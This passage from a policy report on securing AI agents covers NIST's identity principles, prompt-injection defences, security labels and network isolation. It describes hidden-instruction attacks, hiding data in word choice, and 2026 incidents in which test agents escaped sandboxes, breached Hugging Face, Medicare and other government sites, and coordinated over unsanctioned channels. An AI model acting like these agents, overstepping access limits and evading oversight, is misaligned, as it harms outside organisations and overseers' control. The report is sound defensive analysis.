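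Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. NIST also treats the confused deputy as a problem that no single control solves, and that requires delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions together.

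NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. Some components are well established, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets an application act for a user without holding the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program an identity that others can verify. Methods for passing one person's authority through several agents are less mature.

Biometric Update expects the NCCoE project to produce demonstrations and then a practice guide, but the project's own page is more tentative. In mid-November 2026, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as "potential". NCCoE was asking whether a demonstration would be the best response and had not yet produced a draft project description. A NIST workshop report published that month, covered in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*,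 again recorded calls for stronger governance of agents' accounts, credentials and permissions. An agency that deploys an agent now can follow the principles, but it will have to design and test the arrangement itself.

### Removing rights from a mail agent

The agency can also avoid some of the problem by granting fewer rights. Suppose the benefits agent can read mail from outside, open any case file and send mail to any address. Someone emails the office a letter with a hidden instruction to open five named claimants' files and send their contents to an outside address. Together, these three rights allow the agent to follow the instruction and leak the data. Removing any one of them would prevent this leak, but the office would lose a different function in each case.

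If the agent can't read outside mail, a stranger can no longer put instructions directly into its context. The office loses the most from this restriction, because a clerk has to read each letter and enter the reference number and the new rent into a form. The agent can still update the file and write the reply. Old letters in the case files might still contain hidden instructions, and staff could still misuse the agent. The office could recover part of the benefit by having a separate model, with no other rights, read the letters and fill in the form. A field that accepts only a number can't carry an instruction, although the number may be wrong.

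Without access to case files, the agent would have no claimants' records to leak. A hostile letter could at most make it send a false or embarrassing message in the office's name, or pass on something from other letters it has read. It could still acknowledge letters, explain which form to use and forward mail to the right team. But it could not answer the claimant who wrote about her rent, and answering letters like hers was the reason for having the agent.

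Without the right to send mail, the agent can still read the letter, find the file and draft a reply for a clerk to check and send. The hidden instruction may still work on the model, but the stolen details end up in a draft inside the office. Replies are no longer instant and checking them takes a clerk's time, but the clerk can also catch a reply that misstates someone's entitlement. The protection weakens if clerks stop reading the drafts, and it fails if the agent can send data out another way, such as through a web search or a shared calendar.

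For most benefits offices, the right to send is probably the first to remove, since a person should read letters about money before they go out. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, goes further and advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical environments. If the claims database counts as such an environment, this advice rules out an agent that both reads outside mail and opens case files, even if it cannot send anything. The stricter position makes sense where an agent can also alter records, because an attacker could then do damage without getting any data out.

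Dividing the three rights among three agents adds little protection if the agents can pass text to one another freely. The agent that reads mail can forward the hidden instruction, the one with file access can act on it, and the third can send the result. The Five Eyes agencies suggest separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with strict controls on each handover. In this office, the mail-reading agent could pass on a reference number and a rent figure, but no free text.

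An office that needs all three rights can narrow them instead. It can let the agent open only the file that matches the letter and send mail only to the address already on that file, which the agent cannot change. Hidden instructions in a letter could then do little more than make the agent send a claimant her own information. A stranger who quotes her reference number could still trigger that message, and a former husband who still has access to her email account could read it.

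## Separating classified and sensitive information

Access rights determine which files an agent can open, but not where the contents go afterwards. The benefits agent may be allowed to read two claimants' files in one morning. If it then mentions one claimant's debts in a letter to the other, no access check has failed. Military computing has dealt with this problem since the 1960s, because a program that can read a secret can usually also copy it.

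### Clearance, need to know and the Bell-LaPadula rules

*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) describes the US military rules that early secure computers had to reproduce. Information is unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, in rising order of sensitivity. A person's clearance is the level up to which investigators consider them trustworthy. The person must also need the information for their job. For some subjects, such as nuclear weapons, this need to know takes the form of a compartment, and a reader needs clearance for every compartment marked on a document.

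A label therefore consists of a level and a set of compartments. The label (a, C) dominates the label (b, D) if a is at least as high as b and C contains every compartment in D. Someone with top secret clearance but no nuclear compartment can't read a confidential nuclear document, because (top secret, none) doesn't dominate (confidential, nuclear).

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, turned these rules into a mathematical model in which programs stand in for their users. They defined a compromise as access by someone without the right clearance or need to know, and they wanted certainty, not just a high probability, that none could occur inside the computer. Two rules summarise the model as they later developed it:

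- No reading up: a program cannot read information above its user's clearance.
- No writing down: a program cannot move information to a lower level, for example by copying a secret file into an unclassified one.

In the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (1974), Bell explained why writing down is banned. A program that has a secret file and an unclassified file open at the same time might copy text from one to the other. The system would still list the second file as unclassified, so every later check would rely on a false label. The rule therefore forbids a program from holding both files open at once, even if it copies nothing. Bell exempted only programs shown never to mix levels.

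### The agent's working context

An agent cannot qualify for that exemption, because anything in its context can influence what the model writes. A secret paragraph may shape a summary even if none of its wording appears there, or it may have no effect, and nobody can reliably tell which by reading the summary.

Bell's model allowed a program to drop to a lower security level once it had closed its higher-level files. That rule doesn't work for an agent, because the text stays in its context after the file closes. The context has to count as an open file until someone clears it.

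Suppose an agent's context contains inputs with labels L₁ to Lₙ. Any of these inputs may have influenced the agent's output, so the output may reveal something about any of them. To be safe, the output's label must dominate all of the input labels. The lowest label that does so is called their join, written L₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Lₙ. It combines the highest level among the inputs with every compartment that appears on any of them. If an agent reads a secret nuclear document and a confidential satellite document, its output is secret and carries both compartments, even if it only answers a question about satellites.

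Civilian offices can use lists of permitted readers instead of levels. The join of several lists is the set of people who appear on all of them. If one file is open to claimant A and the caseworkers, and another to claimant B and the caseworkers, only the caseworkers may read text based on both. Once the agent has read both files, it can't write to either claimant until it starts again with an empty context.

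The drawback of the safe rule is that labels only go up. ADEPT-50, a system installed at the Pentagon, labelled each new file according to the most sensitive material its user had opened since logging in. Landwehr notes that this can over-classify data. An agent that reads one secret report in the morning would label a canteen notice it writes that afternoon as secret. If it saves notes to memory, the notes carry the label into the next day's work.

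Over-classification also weakens security. Staff who need to read an over-classified canteen notice will ask someone to lower its label, and they will soon make many such requests. Landwehr warned that routine downgrading makes mistakes and deliberate leaks harder to detect.

### Aggregation

The safe rule can also set a label too low, because a combination of facts may be more sensitive than any of them alone (the aggregation problem). In Landwehr's example, a picture of the Statue of Liberty and a caption reading "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" could each be unclassified, but together they might be top secret.

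Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security business, described a military version at the November summit covered by MeriTalk. In his hypothetical, an AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, all properly protected. Someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The maintenance data might show that a brigade's vehicles need a part, the supply data that the part will take ten weeks to arrive, and the deployment data that the brigade leaves in six weeks. By combining these facts, the system identifies a weak unit that no single document identifies.

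Lee has security products to sell, but the problem is real and much older than AI. Landwehr observed in 1981 that a single database query could combine sources in ways that would be infeasible with paper records. An agent makes this even easier, because the user doesn't have to know which sources to combine. Anthropic gives a civilian example in which an agent deduces salaries from budgets and offer letters.

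Software outside the model can record which datasets an agent has opened and raise the label when a dangerous combination occurs. But someone has to list those combinations in advance, and 20 datasets can be combined in more than a million ways. It is more practical to give each task only a few datasets and to handle questions like Lee's at a higher classification level from the start. The Bell-LaPadula rules allow a secret-level agent to read less sensitive data, so it could answer the question and keep the answer at that level.

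### One agent per level

The simplest way to keep classification levels apart is to run a separate agent for each one, with its own memory, tools and credentials. The unclassified agent then cannot leak secrets, because it never receives them. This protection doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but it requires separate networks. An agent with a route to the internet can send data out, as allegedly happened on NIPRNet.

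Running a separate agent for each classification level is expensive. It also keeps material over-classified, because everything the secret-level agent writes stays secret until someone reviews it. Nor does it separate cases within a level. Two investigators with the same clearance may have no need to know about each other's sources, so an agent that serves both needs a fresh context and separate memory for each case.

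The model itself can also carry information between classification levels. According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the Pentagon plans secure facilities where companies could train models directly on classified data. Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center warned that such a model might reveal the name of a human source to military users without the right clearance. The safe rule implies that a model trained on secret material is itself secret, and so is everything it produces. An operator who used that model in the unclassified agent would undo the separation.

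### Tracking labels through an agent's steps

Information-flow control is more flexible: software labels data and tracks the labels through each step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which records who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it comes from a trusted source. Integrity rules mirror those of Bell and LaPadula and, as *SPA* (2026) explains, stop untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs.

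In the basic version of the method, the software labels the context with the join of the labels on everything in it. When the model requests an action, the request inherits that label, and a reference monitor called the policy engine checks the request. One policy blocks important actions, such as payments, if untrusted text has influenced the request. Another blocks a message unless every recipient is allowed to read everything that went into it. If the benefits agent had read both claimants' files, this policy would stop it from sending a letter to either claimant.

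FIDES avoids some of the over-labelling by keeping data out of the context. When a tool returns data that would raise the context's label, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. An agent with an unclassified context could then forward a secret report to a mailbox cleared for secret material without reading the report. The policy engine would still check the report's own label against the recipients.

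These protections do not stop information from leaking through the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues guarantee only what they call explicit secrecy, which means that the system blocks forbidden direct flows of data. Suppose an agent refreshes a public web page only if a secret file confirms that an exercise will go ahead. The request contains nothing from the file, yet anyone who monitors visits to the page learns whether the exercise will go ahead. To prevent such leaks, the system would have to forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

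*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that this guarantee, explicit secrecy, is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and that leaks through control can then be efficient. Agents fit this description closely because the text they read determines what they do next. The gap may be tolerable in a benefits office, but a foreign intelligence service has the patience to exploit it. Label tracking is therefore better suited to separating cases within one classification level than to replacing the separation between secret and unclassified systems.

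The labels and policies also need protection. *enclawed* (2026) describes a design for an AI assistant gateway that handles regulated data, including controlled unclassified information. The design uses Bell-LaPadula levels and requires the host computer to impose the policy, so that users and add-on modules can't change it. *SPA* notes that some systems use richer rules than simple labels, but that their guarantees then depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

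### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Another remedy, aimed at prompt injection, divides the work between two models, like the form-filling arrangement suggested for the benefits office. A privileged model chooses actions without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) attributes this "dual-LLM" pattern to the programmer Simon Willison.

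FIDES combines this pattern with labels. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. The quarantined model reads the emails and may return only "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email can cause a wrong answer or a false calendar entry, but it can't give the planner new instructions.

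*Language-Based Agent Control* proposes a looser arrangement in which the model that reads untrusted text can have tools, but labels restrict which ones it may use afterwards. This allows more kinds of work, though the protection depends on the labels being correct rather than on withholding all tools from the model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with 36 attacker goals. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each design completed without an attack, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column is the simple average across the four settings.

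| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. No attacks succeeded against any design once checks were added, but the ordinary agent then completed only half as many tasks. FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text.

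The zero should be treated with some caution because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the test could target, so the labels were right by design. A real office would have to label its own data and would make mistakes. The tested version also hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The figures therefore measure the downside of resisting prompt injection, and the downside of keeping secrecy levels apart could be quite different.

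Some of the failures happened because GPT-4o, an old model, confused variable names or called tools unnecessarily. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better. But other tasks failed because the policy worked as intended, as when the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions to make a payment. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks required the agent to choose its next step from what it had read. The policy would still block those steps with a better model, although restricted answers such as "yes" or "no", which the tested version did not use, could recover some of the tasks. Handling a benefits office's post often involves such steps, because the letter determines what has to happen next.

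### Human review before release

All of these designs need some way to lower a label, or information would never leave the highest level it reached. A person usually makes that decision by judging when a document no longer contains the sensitive parts of its sources, which Landwehr calls the sanitisation problem.

A reviewer who sees only the agent's draft can't solve this problem. A sentence such as "the northern route is preferable" may look harmless unless the reviewer knows that it is based on an intercepted message. The software should therefore show the reviewer which sources were in the agent's context, including those the draft doesn't cite. Even then, a compromised program can hide information in ordinary output. Landwehr gives the example of varying the line spacing, and a model could do the same with its choice of words.

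A fixed format leaves less room for hidden information than free text, which takes much longer to check. If an unclassified logistics office needs only a delivery date, the secret-level agent can propose a date and the reviewer can release that single field. Reviewers approve by reflex when requests are frequent, so review works best as an occasional step after separate agents and fresh contexts have kept most material at the right classification level.

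### The Pentagon's classification pilot

Every control described so far relies on correct labels. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) points out that a system can obey both Bell-LaPadula rules even after someone has declassified every document to the lowest level and everyone can read everything. Whoever assigns the labels therefore affects security as much as whoever enforces them.

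The Pentagon now plans to use AI for that job. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered a small first deployment in a memo dated 5 October 2026. The memo sets a 180-day deadline, in early April 2027. It puts the Air Force secretary in charge of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools the Air Force developed, and gives oversight to the under secretary for intelligence and security. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) covered the rollout on 24 November.

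The department has strong reasons to change its current process. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), an Air Force notice from August described hundreds of classifying officials using outdated programs, along with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, the initial decisions that information needs protection. Specially designated officials have historically made these decisions. The quoted phrase could mean a searchable record of officials' decisions or a system that decides for them, which would be far riskier. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use. The published descriptions do not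 show that ACME is an agent, but its labels could determine what agents are allowed to read.

If ACME sets a label too low, it may permanently expose a military capability or plan. The controls would then let an unclassified agent read the document and quote it freely. If ACME sets a label too high, an ally may not receive a warning in time. Under the safe rule, the excessive label would also spread to everything an agent wrote after reading the document. Officials can lower the label later, but that doesn't help if the operation is already over.

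Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification, and that most of the information probably isn't sensitive enough for an error to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that adversaries might obtain wrongly shared material through allies with weaker security. He was also concerned about aggregation, where an adversary pieces together a secret from separately declassified documents. A tool that checks one page at a time would miss this risk even if it labelled every page correctly.

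An overall accuracy figure would hide the most serious errors, which are labels set too low. If ACME processed the whole paper backlog and made this error on just 0.1% of pages, it would under-classify 140,000 of them. The pilot should measure labels set too low separately from labels set too high, against labels that experts have assigned without seeing ACME's answers. It should also test whether text planted in a document can cause the system to lower the label. Wallin questioned how short the pilot seemed, and a small, brief trial is likely to miss rare but serious errors.

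Until such results exist, the Pentagon could let ACME raise labels automatically but require an official to approve any reduction. This would guard against wrongly lowering a label, which cannot be undone, but would do little to reduce over-classification or the backlog, the main reasons for the pilot. Officials could ease both problems by approving reductions for whole categories of low-risk records, such as old canteen contracts, after checking a sample, and reviewing individually only those that mention people, weapons or plans.

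## Network isolation and the incidents of 2026

Access checks and labels protect a system only when an agent's requests pass through them. Network isolation restricts which computers the agent can reach, which limits the damage from requests that bypass those controls. It also prevents some useful work, so operators are often tempted to loosen it.

### Degrees of isolation

In a segmented network, firewalls divide an organisation's computers into zones and pass only approved traffic between them. If a benefits agent running in the claims zone is hijacked, it can't reach payroll, but it can still reach everything in its own zone and often the internet. Zones also tend to share services, such as logins, backups and software updates, and each shared service connects zones that look separate on a network diagram. An agent can't do work that spans zones, such as checking a claimant's earnings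 against tax records, until someone opens a route between them, and every new route makes the zones less separate.

A stricter arrangement sends all outgoing traffic through a monitored gateway, which blocks traffic to any destination that isn't on a list. It could have blocked a transfer like the one alleged on NIPRNet, unless someone had put the website on the list. But the list doesn't control what happens at a permitted destination. If it includes a site where anyone can post, the agent can publish data there. If the agent's model runs in a vendor's cloud, the vendor has to be on the list and receives whatever is in the agent's context. A gateway also makes open-ended web research impossible, because nobody can list in advance the pages a research question will require.

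A disposable environment limits how long damage lasts. The operator creates a temporary virtual computer for one task and deletes it afterward, along with any malicious program or false memory entry left behind. Deletion does not recover data that has already left the environment, or undo changes to systems that remain, such as the claims database. Deletion also rules out work that depends on memory, such as following one claimant's appeal over several months. The operator can save the agent's notes elsewhere, but then a false entry can survive too.

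A physically separate network has no cable or radio link to any other network, so an agent on it can't send a secret to the internet and a remote attacker can't reach the agent. But staff still have to bring in software updates, often on removable media, because skipping them leaves known flaws open. Hidden instructions in an imported document work just as well on a separate network. Visiting engineers connect their laptops, and people can carry data out. The benefits agent could not exchange email with claimants on such a network, and the office could use only models that it runs on its own machines.

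A benefits office could reasonably combine the first three. Each letter would get a disposable environment in a separate zone, behind a gateway that allows connections only to the claims database, the mail server and the model's vendor. Email can carry data anywhere, so the office would still need its rule about recipients.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

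The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It ran with reduced safeguards, and its tasks required it to find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. About 1,200 of them, in separate sandboxes, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

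Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what that meant.

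Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

A similar mistake occurred at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that Irregular meant its tests to run offline but that a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the website.

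The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

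By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on a public website. Deleting the agents' virtual machines would not have removed those accounts. The sandbox protected AISI but not the agents' targets, which were outside it. AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

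### How to verify isolation

An operator's belief that an agent is isolated is poor evidence that it is. OpenAI had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the July incident, and a heading in its technical report still describes the setting of such tests as "a secure environment". Irregular thought its tests were offline. AISI knew its agents were online, but had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments.

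An independent inspector could start by mapping every permitted connection, with an arrow from system A to system B wherever A can send requests to B. The agent can potentially reach any system that a chain of arrows leads to from its environment. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had a limited internet connection. The internet was therefore two arrows away from the sandboxes. A tester who only tried to open a web page from the sandbox would have failed and might have reported that the agent was isolated.

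The inspector should build the map from the actual equipment's settings, since a design document would have shown Irregular's tests as offline. The inspector should then test the isolation from inside, with the same access as the agent, by trying to contact an outside server they control and checking its records for anything that arrived. A capable agent should also make some of these attempts, inside a replica that holds no real data, because it may try routes that a human tester would not. OpenAI says it is now investing in using its models to test its isolation continuously.

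In a more demanding test, the operator simulates the failure of one barrier by giving the inspector full control of a shared service, and the inspector checks whether a second barrier still blocks access to the internet. OpenAI's new controls are meant to meet this standard, so that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet.

The inspector should also set off a harmless violation and time the response. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that monitoring was not running on the tests.

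Passing all these tests would show only that this inspector found no way out on that day. Operators need to repeat the tests after any change to the network and whenever they adopt a more capable model. Physical separation is easier to verify because an inspector can look for cables and radio equipment, but the inspector also has to examine how updates and removable media get in.

The inspector also has to be free to choose what to examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI limited the scope to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the forbidden internet access in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. METR, the research organisation that employs two of the three investigators, has since set out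 what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder, the list includes complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved.

Outsiders may have to rely on what a developer chooses to disclose. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to communicate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

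### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal run by the Australian government agency Services Australia, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

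OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
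| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

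OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach, counting in Australian time. Some accounts give 84 days because they count from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document what its agent had done, then waited at least another 29 before telling the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That might justify a delay of a few days, but the flaw stayed open the whole time, and anyone else could have found it.

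Services Australia caused some of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Staff then took four days to confirm the flaw. They rated the incident's impact as "low", which is reasonable given what the agent apparently took, but the rating doesn't account for the agency's failure to notice the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

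The agency was also reluctant to publicize the breach. On 18 September its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. A rule requiring developers to tell the affected agency would therefore not guarantee that the public finds out.

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It reported a further case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

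### US government websites

The US cases that OpenAI has confirmed were milder. One agent found a login exposed online and used it to retrieve data from the Census Bureau. The data were publicly available, but Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that OpenAI accepted the agent should not have used the login. Other agents copied public information from the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and shared it on an online forum. The SEC said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information.

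A third case is less certain. The security company Transluce said an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. DiMolfetta (2026) presents the attempt as fact in the headline, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. OpenAI said it was still investigating, and the department found no sign of any effect on its website or databases, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. A failed attempt might have no visible effect, so the department's finding does not settle whether one occurred. Transluce also found suspicious activity involving websites linked to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

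### Australia's response

The inquiry's bipartisan committee sent its early advice to the Prime Minister on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also called for an immediate review of the protections on the government's own data. This review is as important as placing the experts, because experts inside OpenAI could not have fixed the Medicare portal.

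On 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory requirements, including independent evaluation of models and prompt reporting of incidents, and for a new regulator to enforce them. The committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, later that month. The law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), explains that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain mandatory disclosures to penalise the company that made them, though regulators could still investigate independently. This would give companies less reason to delay a report for legal review.

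The government has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate urgent review, according to UA.News's summary of a Guardian report. One recommendation is to consider an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. None of this is law yet, and Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

### Agents that a public body never bought

Services Australia had not bought the agent that entered its portal, so it could not have limited the agent's credentials or shut it down. A customer can put notification clauses in its contracts, but these apply only to its suppliers. Any public body with a website is exposed in the same way. OpenAI says its models often turn to government websites because they are authoritative sources, so a reliable statistics portal attracts research agents.

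Agents can also do harm without gaining access to internal systems. Fortune reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. That many requests could make a small agency's website unusable.

An organisation harmed by an AI agent may not be able to tell whose agent it was, as Hugging Face found. The developer has better records, but searching them is slow and expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025. A public body that hasn't yet been notified can't assume that no agent got into its systems.

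Kwon suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. The advice is sound, although it leaves the victims to pay. An agency can keep its public website on a separate network from its case records, so that an intruder who takes over the website finds no claimants' files. It can publish statistics as plain files instead of through an old portal that runs queries on request. It can also search the web for its own exposed logins and cancel them. Someone should read the security inbox every day, including weekends.

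### From capability tests to ordinary use

Most of the incidents occurred under conditions unlikely to arise in an ordinary office. AISI removed filters that customers normally have, and some of its agents wrongly believed that the task had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, but it has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions.

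That reduction is large, but the developer measured it with its own test, built after the incident. It also may not apply to a department that connects a model to its own scaffolding, without ChatGPT's software or instructions. Attacks could still be frequent in a large organisation. If one run in 50 led to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 5,000, so a department whose agents handled 5,000 tasks a day could expect about one attack a day. Answering letters gives an agent far less reason to attack anything than a hacking test does, so the true rate should be much lower, but nobody has published it.

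The Medicare case is harder to dismiss as a product of hacking tests because the agent's task was ordinary research, although it also happened during an evaluation with fewer safeguards than usual. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research tasks (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*). Office work also includes requests that an agent can't properly fulfil, such as finding a figure that no one has published. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some of its agents broke them even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

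The incidents are therefore good evidence of what a capable agent can do if it tries to leave its network, but not of how often an office agent will try. A department could estimate how often its own agents try by searching their logs for refused connections and for logins the agents had no reason to use.

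## Stopping agents, reversing actions and keeping records

If an agent gets past its access and network limits, someone has to stop it. Shutting it down completely takes several steps, although the term "kill switch" suggests only one. If an office completes only some of them, the harm may continue.

### The steps of a shutdown

Suppose a hidden instruction in a letter leads the benefits agent to change the bank details on claimants' files. The office has to:

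1. detect the problem, for example from a sudden rise in changed accounts
2. decide to stop the agent, which requires someone with the authority to do so
3. halt the process, the running program that passes text to the model and carries out its requests
4. revoke the agent's credentials, so that the database and the mail server refuse them
5. stop any sub-agents and cancel any jobs the agent has queued
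6. restore the correct bank details.

If the office only halts the agent's process, sub-agents on other servers keep running. The agent's access token still opens the database for anyone who has a copy. A payment run that the agent scheduled for midnight will still start, because the job sits in the payment system's own queue. Any false memory entry remains and can misdirect the agent after a restart. Writing in TechRadar, an executive of the security company Mitiga points to leftovers that are easier to overlook, including newly authorised apps, published software packages and webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another).

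Revoking credentials is often more urgent than halting the process, because it affects every copy of the agent that uses them, including copies the office hasn't found. But some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it, so the office needs to test that revocation works.

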